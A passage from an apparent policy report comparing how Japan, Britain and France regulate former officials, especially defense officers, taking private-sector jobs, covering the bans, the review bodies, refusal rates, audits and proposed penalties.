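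The Commission began work only in 2012 because the opposition Democratic Party had blocked the appointment of its members, according to the *ACCSM+3 International Symposium* paper. For more than three years, the new bans were in force without the body that the law had created to enforce them.

The ministry usually investigates a suspected breach first. The Commission can join the inquiry if necessary, or conduct its own where there is a particular need, as the Cabinet Office explains. Witnesses who obstruct the Commission's inquiry or lie to it can go to prison for up to three years, but the official under investigation is exempt from this penalty. Britain's Civil Service Commission, by contrast, relies on what the applicant and the old department tell it. The Japanese Commission can only recommend discipline, and the ministry decides whether to impose it.

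The Commission can also exempt an official from the job-seeking ban, allowing the official to approach an interested firm, if the official has little discretion over the firm's affairs, the firm has asked for the official's advanced expertise, the official is taking over a family business, or the firm has openly advertised the post. The approach must also not threaten fair administration. If a manager then joins the firm, the manager's old ministry must publish the manager's name and the total value of its subsidies to and contracts with the firm, for up to two years while the manager works there. Outsiders can then see how much money connects the ministry and the firm, which a list of names and employers would not show.

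A government job center, the Center for Personnel Interchanges between the Government and Private Entities, now legally does some of the job placement that ministries used to do. It runs a website of vacancies for officials aged 45 and over, checks whether each employer has a conflict of interest with the applicant, and lets companies approach registered officials. For people who take early retirement, it pays private recruitment firms to help but does not handle individual cases itself. The center has no road projects of its own, so a company that wants a favor from the transport ministry gains little by hiring through it.

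### Penalties

Officials who break the placement or job-seeking bans face discipline. They can go to prison for up to three years if they did, or promised to do, something improper in their duties in return for a job for themselves or a colleague. This offense comes closest to the delayed bribe, and prosecutors would have to prove a link between the job and the act.

A retiree who breaks the lobbying ban faces a civil fine of up to ¥100,000. If the retiree asked for something unlawful, the penalty rises to a year in prison or a ¥500,000 fine, and an official who complies faces the same. The ¥100,000 fine would mean little to a former vice-minister on a company board, so for lawful requests the deterrent is mostly the risk of exposure. Former managers who fail to report a job can also face a fine of up to ¥100,000.

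Someone found to have broken the rules after starting a new job may have to leave it and return a corresponding amount of pay, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *再就職等規制・届出制度*, a leaflet for officials considering a new job. That could cost far more than the fines. Companies face no penalty under these rules for asking a ministry to send them a retiree, and Japan has no equivalent of Spain's contracting ban.

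### From approving jobs to forbidding conduct

Under the old law, the authorities had to decide in advance whether a job was acceptable. Most jobs no longer need that approval. An official may join a firm that she supervised until a week earlier, as long as she sought the job only after leaving office and nobody in government arranged it.

The change has advantages for Japan. The earlier two-year ban, which the authorities could waive, did nothing to stop ministries from placing retirees in companies, and waivers gave those placements official support. The new rule bans ministries from arranging such jobs. It also leaves officials free to get jobs on their own merits, which helps recruitment, and spares the state from reviewing thousands of harmless jobs.

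The drawback is that the state must prove what people said to one another. Unlike an official who must ask permission to take a job, one who made a forbidden phone call has good reason to keep quiet about it. Someone who arranged a job while in office can wait until after retirement to send in an application, and the record will show nothing wrong. The Ministry of Defense's 2022 handbook for members of the forces, *自衛隊員の再就職等規制*, describes an actual case in which a placement officer planned with a company to make it look as though a colleague had applied only after retiring.

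The placement ban binds serving officials, so retirees can still help officials find jobs. According to the ministry's handbook, members may get an introduction from a former member if no serving member other than designated placement staff is involved. The symposium paper notes that former officials now help to place retirees on behalf of ministries. It also reports an argument that the reform has made it harder for officials to find jobs, while others think they still do better than ordinary job seekers. Neither view is enough to show whether the reform has reduced favors to companies.

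Even if everyone followed Japan's rules, some harms would remain. Without a waiting period, a company can hire a regulator while their knowledge and contacts are fresh. An official who expects to work in an industry later can also go easy on all its firms without speaking to any of them.

### Rules for the Self-Defense Forces

The Self-Defense Forces had no equivalent rules in law until October 2015, although the defense ministry had issued a notice against placement in 2009. The three bans in the Self-Defense Forces Act closely follow those for the civil service and also apply to the ministry's civilian officials. Captains and lower ranks may seek jobs with interested firms while in service.

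The main difference is who enforces them. According to the Cabinet Office's *自衛隊法における再就職等規制の概要*, a summary of the rules for the forces, the Re-employment Surveillance Commission oversees generals, admirals and civilian officials, who retire later, while a personnel council inside the Ministry of Defense oversees most other uniformed members. Japan's most senior officers therefore have an outside reviewer, whereas Britain's lost theirs in October 2025. But the Commission only examines how a general got the job and, unlike ACOBA, does not judge whether the job is suitable.

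The ministry can still find jobs for the group that retires young. The defense minister designates staff in the forces' job support offices, who may tell companies about these members and ask for vacancies. The exception doesn't cover generals, and army placement staff broke the rules by helping to find jobs for them. It also doesn't seem to cover jobs at a company with which the member has a conflict of interest. In the case of the disguised application, the colleague could not use the support system because his work involved the company.

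The exception is reasonable because members of the forces leave early. Most career members retire between 55 and 57, and members on fixed terms leave between their twenties and their mid-thirties, according to *退職自衛官の雇用ガイド*, a guide for employers from 自衛隊援護協会, a non-profit association that supports retired members. With a license from the labor minister, the association runs free job placement from seven branches and works closely with the forces' own support offices. A sergeant with a family to support could fairly complain if the state made him retire at 55 and then refused to help him.

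The risk lies in the higher ranks. The group that retires young includes colonels, some of whom will have managed equipment programs. The staff who look for jobs for them work for the same ministry that awards the contracts, and defense companies are likely to want to please it. The conflict check protects against a colonel favoring a company in his own work, but it does less to stop the company from hiring him to please the ministry.

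### More job support from 2025

Difficulty recruiting has pushed the ministry toward more of this help. Asia News Network reported that the share of the forces' posts that were filled fell by five percentage points in the four years to the end of fiscal 2024. Young people may hesitate to join an employer that will retire them in their fifties, and the ministry hopes that better prospects afterward will reassure them.

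At the end of 2024, ministers adopted a policy on pay, working conditions and later careers for members of the Self-Defense Forces. In the Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Friday, March 7, 2025* (2025), the minister announced arrangements to place retired members with railways, telecommunications companies, fire departments, makers of fire equipment and the disaster departments of local governments. Most of these employers probably sell the ministry little or nothing, so retirees who work for them have little reason to ask former colleagues for favors. If the ministry can place enough retirees in such jobs, it will depend less on arms companies to hire them.

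The law offered job support only "upon leaving service", so members got one round of help, in their mid-fifties. Someone who lost the new job at 59 had no claim to further help. The bill planned in January 2026 would let members get help again until they reach 65, when their pensions start. The ministry had first planned to improve the system in fiscal 2028 or later, but moved the date up to fiscal 2026. The change would also keep members in touch with the ministry's job offices for about ten years after they leave, long after the two-year lobbying ban has ended for most of them.

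The planned agency for retired members would go further, offering medical services and family support as well as help finding jobs. Jiji Press reported in August 2026 that the defense minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, had set up a committee in June to design it, drawing on the US Department of Veterans Affairs and similar organizations. The ministry hopes to submit a bill in the Diet session that opens in January 2027 and to establish the agency as early as fiscal 2027. If the agency had its own staff and no part in procurement, it could separate the search for jobs from the award of contracts, as the civil service job center does. That separation would be much weaker if the ministry staffed the agency with officers who were due to return to procurement jobs.

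## What official registers and published decisions show

Britain and France count the jobs their reviewers examine, and British departments also publish individual decisions. Japan reviews few jobs in advance, so its records mainly show where former officials went to work.

### British caseloads before and after October 2025

ACOBA dealt with more than 370 cases in 2024–25 and 235 in the next six months, an annual rate about a quarter higher. Several offices now share its work, so continuing its count of cases would require adding up their separate records.

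Stuart (2026) told the Cabinet Office minister in a letter that the Civil Service Commission had published 21 cases by 25 February 2026, a little over four months after it took over. She did not give the number of applications, or of jobs that the Commission had delayed or advised against. The published cases do not reveal these numbers either, because the Commission normally publishes nothing about jobs that applicants give up. Even if it had advised against half of all jobs, nearly all of its published cases could still be approvals.

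A shorter list, the Civil Service Commission's *2025/26 Advice*, has 14 entries on 11 people. Three had worked in the prime minister's office and only one, a former second permanent secretary, at the Ministry of Defence. According to the Commission's *Unpaid appointment with the UK's Security and Resilience Industry Suppliers Community* (2025), one of his applications was to chair a body that represents security suppliers. The post is unpaid but puts him in contact with a whole industry, which is a good reason to make the most senior officials apply for unpaid work too.

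Slowness was one of the government's reasons for closing ACOBA. The Commission took about 8 working days to reach provisional advice on lower-risk Level 1 cases and 11 on Level 2 cases. Applications spent longer with other bodies, at 19 days for Level 1 and 41 for Level 2. Stuart asked the minister for help with these outside delays. She also reported that the Commission now had a method for considering late applications, which reviewers had not normally accepted. If the Commission's caseload rises, it may be partly because people who broke the rules are now coming forward.

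Departments keep their own records for directors and deputy directors, and these can be hard to interpret. The Crown Commercial Service arranges purchasing deals for the rest of the public sector, so suppliers have an obvious interest in hiring its senior staff. Its *CCS business appointment rules advice, April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) reports no decisions for the year. Perhaps no senior official left. It is also possible that some left for jobs that did not require an application, or failed to apply when they should have.

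One entry concerns a job similar to those that staff of an international AGI body might take. The science and technology department's *Business appointment rules advice 2026* (DSIT, 2026) covers the government's Head of AI Incubation, who left on 31 March 2026 and joined the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organization, as an AI engineer on 13 April. The department told him to stay out of commercial discussions that could involve the institute while he was still in government. That condition protects decisions he might have made while waiting to leave.

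### French outcomes

In France, former ministers and people who held other sensitive public posts, about 15,000 people, need HATVP's opinion on any private-sector job they want to take within three years of leaving. HATVP can allow the move, allow it on stated conditions (an opinion with reservations), or refuse it as incompatible with the person's old post. Its opinions are binding. It also reviews moves from firms into posts such as minister's adviser, and plans by serving officials to start a business while in office.

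HATVP's *Rapport d'activité 2025* gives the results for 641 opinions, close to the record number of the year before.

| Type of case | Opinions issued | Allowed outright | Allowed with reservations | Refused | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to the private sector | 391 | 16.5% | 78.6% | 4.9% | 46.8 days |
| Former ministers (included in the row above) | 30 | 10% | 80% | 10% | – |
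| Appointments from the private sector | 238 | 26.8% | 73.2% | 0% | 8.6 days |
| Starting a business while in office | 12 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 45 days |
| All cases | 641 | 20.3% | 76.7% | 3.0% | – |

The percentages leave out 30 cases that HATVP set aside without examining the merits, mostly because they fell outside its powers. Of the remaining cases, 369 were moves to the private sector, and HATVP refused about 18 of them. The overall refusal rate of 3% understates how often HATVP stops people from leaving for a firm, because it also counts people moving the other way, none of whom HATVP refused.

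HATVP can refuse a move without finding corruption. It asks whether the person supervised the firm or dealt with its contracts in the last three years, which could make the move a crime, and whether past dealings raise a reasonable doubt about the person's independence. It also asks whether the new job could disrupt the old department, for instance if a former boss pressed subordinates for information. HATVP refuses a move when it thinks no condition could deal with the risk.

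Former ministers had a higher refusal rate, with three refusals in 30 cases. HATVP says their plans are more sensitive, which is plausible, but with so few cases, one more refusal would have raised the rate by more than three percentage points.

HATVP has two months to decide on a move to the private sector, and if it misses the deadline, the law treats its silence as approval. It met every deadline in 2025, so it approved no moves by default that year. The average time to decide on these moves rose from 42.1 days in 2024, which HATVP attributes to a larger share of complicated cases. Much of the work came from political turnover, because France changed governments repeatedly from late 2024 and each change sent ministers and their advisers looking for jobs. A rise in the caseload may therefore reflect only a change of government.

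Officials can challenge an HATVP opinion in the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. In 2025 the court ruled on seven challenges and upheld HATVP in five. In one of the two cases HATVP lost, the Constitutional Council had already struck down the legal provision involved. In the other, the judges disagreed with HATVP's reading of the words "contract of any kind" in the criminal code. This is some evidence that HATVP does not refuse people arbitrarily. But six of the seven cases concerned refusals, and the seventh concerned conditions. An official whom HATVP has wrongly let through has no reason to sue, so the court rarely has a chance to correct decisions that were too lenient.

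HATVP published nearly 200 opinions in 2025. It always publishes those on former ministers, ministers' advisers and the president's staff, and chooses which of the rest to publish. It normally publishes a refusal in full only if the person has spoken about it or gone to court. Outsiders can learn how many people HATVP refused, a figure the British Commission has not disclosed for its own cases, but they can seldom read the reasons.

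### British defense leavers after ACOBA

The Ministry of Defence list for October to December 2025 covers the first quarter after the transfer. It contains nine decisions on eight people of one- or two-star rank or the equivalent. The ministry allowed all nine jobs and imposed no waiting period.

Eight of the nine decisions include the same three conditions: a limit on using inside information, a twelve-month ban on lobbying, and a twelve-month ban on advising on ministry bids and contracts. The table shows what the ministry added.

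| Rank and last post | New employer and role | Start of job | Conditions beyond the usual three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major general, basing and infrastructure | Mitie, strategic officer | 40 days before leaving service | No support for new defense procurement bids for six months after leaving the post |
| One-star post in the ministry's procurement arm | Navantia UK, industrial strategy director | Nine months after | None |
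| Rear admiral, director general | Turner and Townsend, director | Nearly five months after | None |
| Brigadier, Navy chief of staff | Elbit Systems UK, program director | Three days after | None |
| Air commodore, military strategic effects | Lockheed Martin UK, head of strategic engagement (air) | Ten weeks before | No part in company strategy until January 2026 or publication of the defense investment plan, whichever came later |
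| Rear admiral, "Director Develop" | Own consultancy, with four named clients | Four weeks before | Different set: ministry to clear each client for two years; for twelve months, no advice on programs he had worked on and no use of certain company contacts to win work |
| The same rear admiral | Navy Leaders, chairman of a naval event | Four weeks before | None |
| Brigadier, regional commander | Defence Security Inductive Power, non-executive director | Ten months after | None |
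| Commodore, "Civilian Manager" | Deep Ocean, UK defense consultant | Eight days after | None |

Six of the nine jobs are plainly defense work, judging by employer or job title. The ministry treated most of them alike. The brigadier who joined the arms company Elbit after three days got the same conditions as the rear admiral who was to chair a naval event. Standard text saves time and treats people equally, but outsiders cannot tell from it whether anybody considered the particular job. The major general's extra condition also seems to add little, because the usual twelve-month ban on advising on ministry bids already covers most of it.

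Three of the eight people started a new job before their formal last day in service, presumably while using up leave. The air commodore left his post in October and joined Lockheed Martin in December, but remained in service until February.

The conditions run from the last day of service, so the one-star official who joined Navantia nine months after leaving was subject to the twelve-month limits for only eleven weeks in the new job. The brigadier who joined Defence Security Inductive Power was subject to them for less than seven weeks. Both officials' limits had expired by the time the ministry published the list on 24 March 2026, so a competitor who learned of them from the list could not have reported a breach while it was happening.

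Short gaps between leaving a post and starting a new job were fairly common before the transfer. In the first entry on the Ministry of Defence list for late 2024, a digital director joined BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms company, the day after leaving. The list for early 2025 includes a naval base commander who joined GE Vernova Power Conversion, an engineering company, after two days. In the opening entries for the next two quarters, one official moved to Turner and Townsend after 16 days, and the chief operating officer of the ministry's procurement arm became a consultant after three months.

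The Ministry of Defence also published letters on three-star officers on 24 March. One lieutenant general, the former Chief of Joint Operations, had applied to work for DXC Technology, Databricks and AeroMed. DXC has long supplied the ministry and has several multimillion-pound contracts for its computer systems and mission planning. The ministry saw a low risk that the DXC job might look like a reward, because he had confirmed that he had no official involvement with the company in his most recent role. It let him advise DXC's British and American leaders, but barred him for two years from advising on business opportunities in the British defense market.

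The Ministry of Defence was stricter in one respect about Databricks, a data software company, than about DXC, although Databricks had no contracts with the ministry. It barred him from any selling or business development for twelve months, probably because the two job descriptions differed. He had described the DXC role as internal, whereas at Databricks he expected to help with the company's "business campaign" and with projects in Qatar and Ukraine. Most of the one- and two-star decisions are not tailored to the job in this way.

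In both letters, however, the ministry says it took account of ACOBA's advice on defense leavers who joined "investment firms". Neither DXC nor Databricks is an investment firm, so somebody may have copied the sentence from an earlier letter.

### Defense moves in separate registers

Britain sorts former officials by the department they left, so no single list covers all former military officers. The Civil Service Commission's *Application from Lieutenant General Stuart Skeates* (2026) concerns an officer of the same rank as the one who joined DXC. Skeates's last government job was running migration operations at the Home Office, so the Commission advised on his work for Singularity Defence Corporation, and the Ministry of Defence's list would not show it.

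Records of a company's hiring can also be spread over several registers. ACOBA handled the former army chief's move to STARK in September 2025. Two months later STARK Defence, apparently the same company, was one of the four clients of the rear admiral in the table. To count the senior officers working for the company, a researcher would have to search the records of ACOBA, the Ministry of Defence and the Commission, and then look for officers below one-star rank, whose jobs the ministry does not list.

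In Japan, 40% of the senior defense officials who took private jobs in 2005 joined the Defense Agency's top 20 contractors. This is the most useful Japanese figure because, unlike a count of approvals, it shows how concentrated retirees' jobs were in companies that depended on the agency. But it predates the present bans.

In France, a separate ethics commission handles the armed forces. HATVP's breakdown of officials covers the state, local and hospital services but not the military, so its 4.9% refusal rate does not show how often military officers are refused.

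Since July 2024, HATVP has also checked some moves for the risk that a foreign power could use the former official to influence French decisions. It examined 30 plans in 2025 and refused none on that ground. The check covers former ministers, members of independent authorities and the heads of the largest local governments, and applies for five years after they leave office instead of the usual three. It doesn't cover other officials, though HATVP thinks extending it to some, such as ambassadors, could make sense. We can therefore learn little from these 30 cases about the security officials whom a foreign power might most want to hire.

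### Moves that leave no record

Reviewers can only count the people who come to them and the breaches that come to light. Civil Service World's *Watchdog rebukes former Ministry of Defence HR chief* cites an old ACOBA annual report that counted five former ministers or officials in one year who had taken jobs without seeking advice. To estimate how many others did the same, somebody would have to list everyone who left, find out where each person works, and compare that with the applications.

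Other moves fall outside the rules. When a former French minister wanted to join the Engie Foundation, the charitable arm of an energy company, HATVP said it had no power to review the job because the foundation sells nothing and so does not count as a firm. Sixteen of the 20 cases that HATVP turned away in this way in 2025 were moves from public office. For most French officials, managers decide whether to allow a move, and they consult HATVP only if a serious doubt remains after the department's ethics adviser has looked at the case. Only 27 of HATVP's 603 opinions on officials in 2025 came from such referrals. HATVP's totals leave out moves that managers approved on their own.

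There is also no record of job offers that officials decline because of the rules, although these refusals may be the rules' most important success. Registers don't record what officials did in office either. If Ruth joins Aldane, her entry will give her old post, her new job and her conditions, but not how she scored the two radar bids. The DXC letter gives more detail than most, naming the supplier's contracts and recording whether the officer had dealt with the company, but the ministry's account is based on what he confirmed himself.

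### Two explanations for a low refusal rate

If a reviewer never refuses a harmless job, its refusal rate is *h* × *s*, where *h* is the share of applications that deserve refusal and *s* is the share of those that it refuses. HATVP's 4.9% refusal rate would result if 4.9% of the moves were unacceptable and it caught them all, or if 49% were unacceptable and it caught one in ten. We cannot tell from the rate alone which is closer to the truth.

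Refusal rates are also hard to interpret because officials who expect a refusal may not apply. Suppose 100 officials receive offers and a strict reviewer would refuse 20 of them. If 15 of those 20 expect a refusal and never apply, the reviewer will refuse 5 of the 85 who apply, or 5.9%. A strict reviewer with a clear reputation can therefore have a low refusal rate because its rules deter officials from applying when they expect a refusal. HATVP encourages this self-screening by publishing summaries of its reasoning so that officials can predict its answers.

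If the Ministry of Defence refused jobs at HATVP's rate, and each decision were independent, it would still approve nine jobs in a row about 64% of the time, so the list for late 2025 is no evidence of leniency. Prospect reported 106 approvals without a refusal over three years. That is stronger evidence, because under the same assumptions a run that long would happen about once in 200 times.

The two groups of applicants differ, though. HATVP sees mainly people in exposed posts, who probably get risky offers more often, and some British applicants may drop a job before the ministry formally refuses it. But defense officials are more likely than most to join firms connected with their old work, so I would expect at least a few refusals in 106 cases. I think the lack of refusals is a reason to suspect that the ministry's review is weak, but not proof.

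A ministry may rely on conditions instead of refusals. HATVP approved almost four fifths of moves to the private sector with conditions in 2025, about 290 in all. These conditions protect the public only if former officials follow them. HATVP can ask a former official for proof, but it has no legal power to demand information from the new employer or the old department. In 2025 it set up a small team to search public sources instead.

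To find out whether a reviewer is lenient, someone independent would have to reread a sample of approved files and count how many should have been refused. Stuart planned to begin audits of British departments in April 2026, including a review of their 2025–26 applications.

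## What audits and inquiries found about enforcement

French and British reviewers allow most moves and attach conditions to many of them, but their registers don't show whether former officials keep to those conditions. Auditors can find out more because they can read a department's files and ask its staff what they did after sending the decision. French auditors have done this and found little follow-up. Japanese investigators have looked into how former officials got their new jobs. British inquiries have mostly examined what should happen to people who break the rules, and governments have been slow to act on their recommendations.

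### France: many conditions, few checks

In 2023 several citizens proposed an inquiry into senior officials' moves to private firms on the website of France's Court of Auditors (Cour des comptes). The court published the results in *Les mobilités entre les secteurs public et privé* (2025). Auditors from the national court and its regional chambers examined the education, higher education, finance, foreign and interior ministries, several senior corps of officials, two elite schools, 42 local authorities and related bodies, and 15 hospitals. They checked procedures on site at the Treasury directorate and one other economic office. They also questioned their own court, 7.5% of whose members were working in the private sector in January 2024.

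The armed forces ministry was not among the five ministries. It only supplied information about its armaments engineers, whom it places in private companies for two or three years to learn skills the ministry lacks. The inquiry therefore shows little about officers who leave to join arms companies.

The auditors could not establish how many people move between the public and private sectors. About 500,000 people leave the French public service every year. A 2019 estimate put the number moving between the sectors at roughly 10,000, but nobody had collected the data to update it. The office that manages hospital doctors could not say how many had left or how many of those moves anyone had checked.

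The quality of the checks varied widely between the three branches of the public service.

| Branch | What the auditors examined | State of the checks | Departures referred to HATVP, 2021–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Five ministries, senior corps, two schools | Fairly effective | – |
| Local government | 42 authorities and related bodies | Still being introduced | 135 |
| Public hospitals | 15 hospitals | Almost none | 15 |

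In local government, the auditors were most worried about two groups. The first was officials who moved to publicly owned companies that compete with private firms. Their managers wrongly assumed that these moves carried no risk because the officials were staying in the public sphere. The second was technical staff who left for private firms to which they had been giving orders as clients, which is Ruth's position with Aldane. Regional auditors reminded authorities of the law and in some cases alerted the criminal courts.

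The ministries applied the procedure but rarely refused anyone. Each of the ministries examined blocked fewer than ten moves between 2020 and 2023. HATVP refused 7% of the cases it decided in 2023, more than twice its share in 2025, although the two figures may not have been calculated in quite the same way. The auditors warned against reading too much into such numbers, because some officials drop their plans after talking to their employer or ethics adviser. Officials who supervise companies already know that it is hard to join one, which supports the idea that strict rules deter people from applying, at least in the most exposed jobs.

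Reviewers based most refusals on the risk that the move would be a crime. Much of the pantouflage offense's effect therefore comes from reviewers stopping moves that might lead to a prosecution, and this effect would not show up in a count of convictions.

Enforcement was weakest after a job had been approved. France's Cour des comptes found that reviewers very often attached conditions but followed them up haphazardly, and that penalties were very rare. We cannot tell from so few penalties whether former officials complied, because hardly anyone was checking.

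The state is also losing some of its power over people who leave. A career civil servant who joins a firm normally takes leave and can keep civil service status for up to ten years in total, so their old ministry still has some power over them. Contract staff keep no such status when they leave, and their number grew by more than 300,000 between 2015 and 2023, including in jobs exposed to conflicts of interest. A newer rule may weaken the state's power over career officials too, by requiring them to return after five years' leave and serve at least 18 months before taking more. The finance inspectorate, one of the senior corps, called this a major irritant that could lead more people to resign.

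The court asked ministries to keep registers of conditions and to have officials promise in writing to respect those conditions for three years. Officials would also have to tell their new employer about them. The corps of mining engineers already uses written promises of this kind. If Ruth had to give Aldane a copy of her promise, the company could not later claim that it didn't know she was barred from contacting her old office, but the promise would not reveal whether she had phoned the office anyway.

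The auditors also wanted HATVP to check systematically on the people with the greatest responsibilities. HATVP cannot demand information from new employers, so these checks could find a former official who appears on a lobbying register but would probably miss one who advises a colleague in private.

HATVP's president, Jean Maïa (2026), partly agrees with the auditors in *Douze ans au service de l'intégrité publique*. Soon after taking office in April 2025, he began a review of the laws behind HATVP's work, with help from a finance inspector and two administrative judges. More than forty people and organizations contributed, including the main employers' federation and the French branch of Transparency International. He concluded that HATVP and managers could divide cases between them better, and that the follow-up of conditions could be improved. He left HATVP's staff and budget out of the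 review because Parliament settles them separately. This is a serious gap, because HATVP needs staff to follow up hundreds of conditions.

Maïa also suggested narrowing the review of moves, especially the part on criminal risk, to focus on real problems. Since most refusals rest on criminal risk, a narrower test could reduce refusals unless reviewers relied more on their doubts about independence. The change could still be sensible, because a reviewer who must avoid every possible prosecution may refuse people who pose no real danger.

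Maïa cites OECD figures in which France meets all the criteria for the quality of its conflict-of-interest rules and 78% of those for putting them into practice, against averages of 80% and 45%. Yet French reviewers rarely check whether former officials obey their conditions, so a country can evidently score well on practice without such checks being common. The European Union's new anti-corruption directive adds little pressure to check, because it lists rules on pantouflage only among the tools that member states may use.

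### Japan: how one inquiry found a hidden system

In its best-known case, Japan's Re-employment Surveillance Commission found in January 2017 that the education ministry's personnel staff had illegally helped a retired bureau chief get a post at Waseda, a private university, and had then tried to cover this up with a false account. The ministry's top civil servant resigned.

The inquiry uncovered a wider system in which a retired personnel official matched former colleagues with jobs. The ministry had in effect moved the work to someone the placement ban did not cover, but its serving staff still broke the law by passing him information. By the end of March 2017, the ministry's own investigation had found 62 breaches.

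These breaches took place in a ministry subject to the bans, and the Commission had been operating since 2012. A low number of recorded breaches may therefore mean only that nobody has looked hard. The case also shows why investigators need to question both sides. The bureau chief's new job at a university was not secret, and a register would have shown it as an ordinary move.

In the defense ministry's own cases, placement staff helped generals or disguised an early application, which suggests that a job support office can be used to arrange forbidden placements. The cases don't show how common such conduct is, but they give more detail about defense than anything the French auditors published.

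### Britain before ACOBA closed

In 2017 a House of Commons committee called ACOBA a toothless regulator. Several later inquiries agreed that the rules needed legal force. One was by the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advised the prime minister on ethics. Its 2021 *Standards Matter 2 Report of Findings* proposed a two-year ban on officials joining a company if they had held "significant and direct responsibility" for policy, regulation or contracts relevant to it. Lobbying bans could last up to five years. Employment contracts would make the rules binding on civil servants and special advisers, and a similar legal arrangement would bind ministers.

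The present rules let a department approve Ruth's move to Aldane with conditions. The committee's proposed rule would have kept her out of the company for two years if she had directly handled its contract, without anyone having to determine whether she had favored it.

The UK government seemed willing to make some changes. In June 2022 it told Lord Pickles, ACOBA's chair, that it was committed to a system based on employment law, but it rejected special legislation, saying this would single out public servants (*Letter to Lord Pickles*, 2022). It also promised more attention to junior grades, where people were moving in and out of the civil service more often. Personnel staff would get training, departments would report each year on how they applied the rules, and people on loan from companies would be told about the rules when they arrived.

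In December 2022 the Commons committee that oversees the civil service repeated many of the earlier recommendations after examining the affair of Greensill Capital, a collapsed finance firm that had employed a former prime minister. The government's required response was more than four months late when the Institute for Government (2023) complained about the delay.

Ministers eventually announced reforms. According to The Independent, Susan Hawley, who ran the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, calculated that the government had accepted fewer than half of the recommendations from two earlier reviews and had rejected nearly a third outright. Those recommendations also covered lobbying and the independence of ethics regulators, so her figures don't measure the government's response to the proposals on later jobs alone.

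One accepted reform was a "ministerial deed", a signed document that would make the rules legally binding on ministers. Spotlight on Corruption's *Britain's revolving door rules are broken* (2024) reported no sign of the reforms nine months after the government had promised them.

Pickles also wanted compliance to be a "formal obligation" and asked for real penalties for the worst breaches. According to Civil Service World's *Pickles urges three immediate reforms to post-government jobs regulation*, he thought the government could make some overdue changes within weeks and without legislation. His opinion deserves weight because his committee dealt with the breaches.

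### Warnings as the system changed

On her final day in October 2025, ACOBA's last chair, Isabel Doverty, wrote to MPs and the head of the Cabinet Office that closing the committee would not be enough (Markson, 2025, *The end of Acoba*). She had been a member since 2021 and had led the committee for six months.

She blamed some of the delay on departments, which tended to treat ACOBA's requests for information as "important but not urgent". The Civil Service Commission's first figures support this, since applications spent more time with other bodies than with the Commission. Changing the adviser does not fix delays caused by departments.

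Doverty also feared that officials in similar positions would be treated differently now that several bodies shared the work. She welcomed the new financial penalty for ministers but wanted everyone covered by the rules to face consequences for breaking them.

She also suggested that departments manage conflicts of interest from the day a person joins. Reviewers usually start thinking about them when someone is about to leave. A specialist on a two-year contract may well have taken the post with a return to industry in mind. If the department learns this at the start, it can keep the specialist away from files on likely employers.

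In March 2026 the prime minister asked the new Ethics and Integrity Commission to review lobbying, financial disclosure and the Business Appointment Rules. The request followed the dismissal of Peter Mandelson as ambassador to the United States. The Cabinet Office's *Ministers order overhaul of Whitehall standards regime* says that the affair had raised questions about vetting and how ministers make direct appointments, and that the government would respond "swiftly" to any recommendations.

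The commission reported in July, after an inquiry that Allott describes as relatively short and focused mostly on lobbying. It recommended that the Cabinet Office explore penalties for breaking the job rules, including penalties for companies that hire former officials. It also wanted a central public register naming people found in serious breach and their employers. At present, a breach by a director might appear only on a department's own website, if at all, and a company that hired several such people would attract little notice.

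Some of its lobbying proposals could help enforce the rules on later jobs. Lobbyists would have to record in a register any communication with ministers, special advisers, or officials of director rank or above. Officials would refuse lobbying meetings with unregistered organizations. Reviewers could then compare the register with their list of people under a lobbying ban, which would be the first independent check on the ban. The register would still not cover calls to officials below director rank, such as the manager of a radar project.

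### The first audits of British departments

Departments decide most British applications, but nobody had audited their processes in this way until 2026. The Civil Service Commission's *The Audit Process* (2026) describes a first round that covered cases below director general level in 20 ministerial departments. The auditors were to share good practice and gather information for later audits, alongside the Commission's regular checks on recruitment. The Commission published the results on 17 September 2026.

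An audit of processes can establish whether a department told its staff about the rules, kept its forms, and imposed similar conditions on similar applications. These checks matter because the departments' published lists give little reasoning. Auditors would have to compare the applicant's old duties with the new job to judge whether an approval was too lenient, and look beyond the file to learn whether the applicant obeyed the conditions.

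The Civil Service Commission also reviewed the rules. It held a public consultation until 1 July and planned interviews and discussions with experts and applicants. It asked what penalties or contractual obligations could make people comply, and whether the public could see enough of the decisions. Stuart, its head, wanted people to understand the rules when they join the civil service, which Doverty also requested. Stuart stressed that movement in and out of government can be "positive".

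The Civil Service Commission published the review on 17 November 2026 and recommended ways to modernize how the government manages departures by senior civil servants, diplomats and special advisers. The recommendations take effect only if ministers adopt them. The Institute for Government's *Modernising post-government employment rules is long overdue* (2026) presents the reform as part of a wider effort to open up the civil service.

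The audits and the review were not set up to cover generals and admirals, whose cases stay with the Ministry of Defence. An audit of the ministry on these terms would examine how it treats a civilian contract manager who joins a missile company, but not a brigadier who does the same. The French inquiry also left out the armed forces ministry, so the most thorough recent reviews in both countries largely passed over the officials most likely to go to work for their former suppliers.

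### The dispute over penalties

Critics of the British system argue that people will ignore rules that carry no penalty. The Ethics and Integrity Commission found some support for this. According to Allott, when somebody breaks the rules, the press reports it and points out that nothing will happen to them. This publicity harms confidence in the system.

But the same commission warned that a legally enforceable system could put talented people off public service, and that harsh penalties could weaken the civil service in the long run. This is a prediction, and its supporters would need to show that penalties, rather than pay or slow procedures, deter people who have not yet applied. Markson reported that Pat McFadden, who blamed slow decisions, wanted quick approval for most applications so that reviewers could concentrate on the few difficult ones. Civil Service World's *Civil Service Commission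 to take on post-government jobs function from mid-September* reports that he also asked the Civil Service Commission for a "culture of support and advice".

His plan to advise late applicants would subject them to conditions, but it also gives officials less reason to ask before starting a job. Reviewers could reduce that risk by publicly recording every late application and treating a second one as a serious breach.

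Opinions also differ on which legal measures would work. Witnesses told the Ethics and Integrity Commission that legal experts had found the rules unenforceable unless the government was prepared to use criminal penalties. The Committee on Standards in Public Life had instead proposed using employment contracts, which the government of 2022 also preferred. Under a contract, a department could ask a court to stop a former official from working for a firm, but English courts enforce such limits only when they are reasonable. The department could also claim damages, but it would struggle to put a figure on the harm done by, for example, one improper phone call.

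French experience suggests that a criminal offense can have an effect even with few trials, though it may also discourage some harmless job moves. In Japan, officials who arrange a job for a colleague normally face only discipline. The ban on doing so did not stop the education ministry from arranging such jobs, and its personnel staff were among those who broke it.

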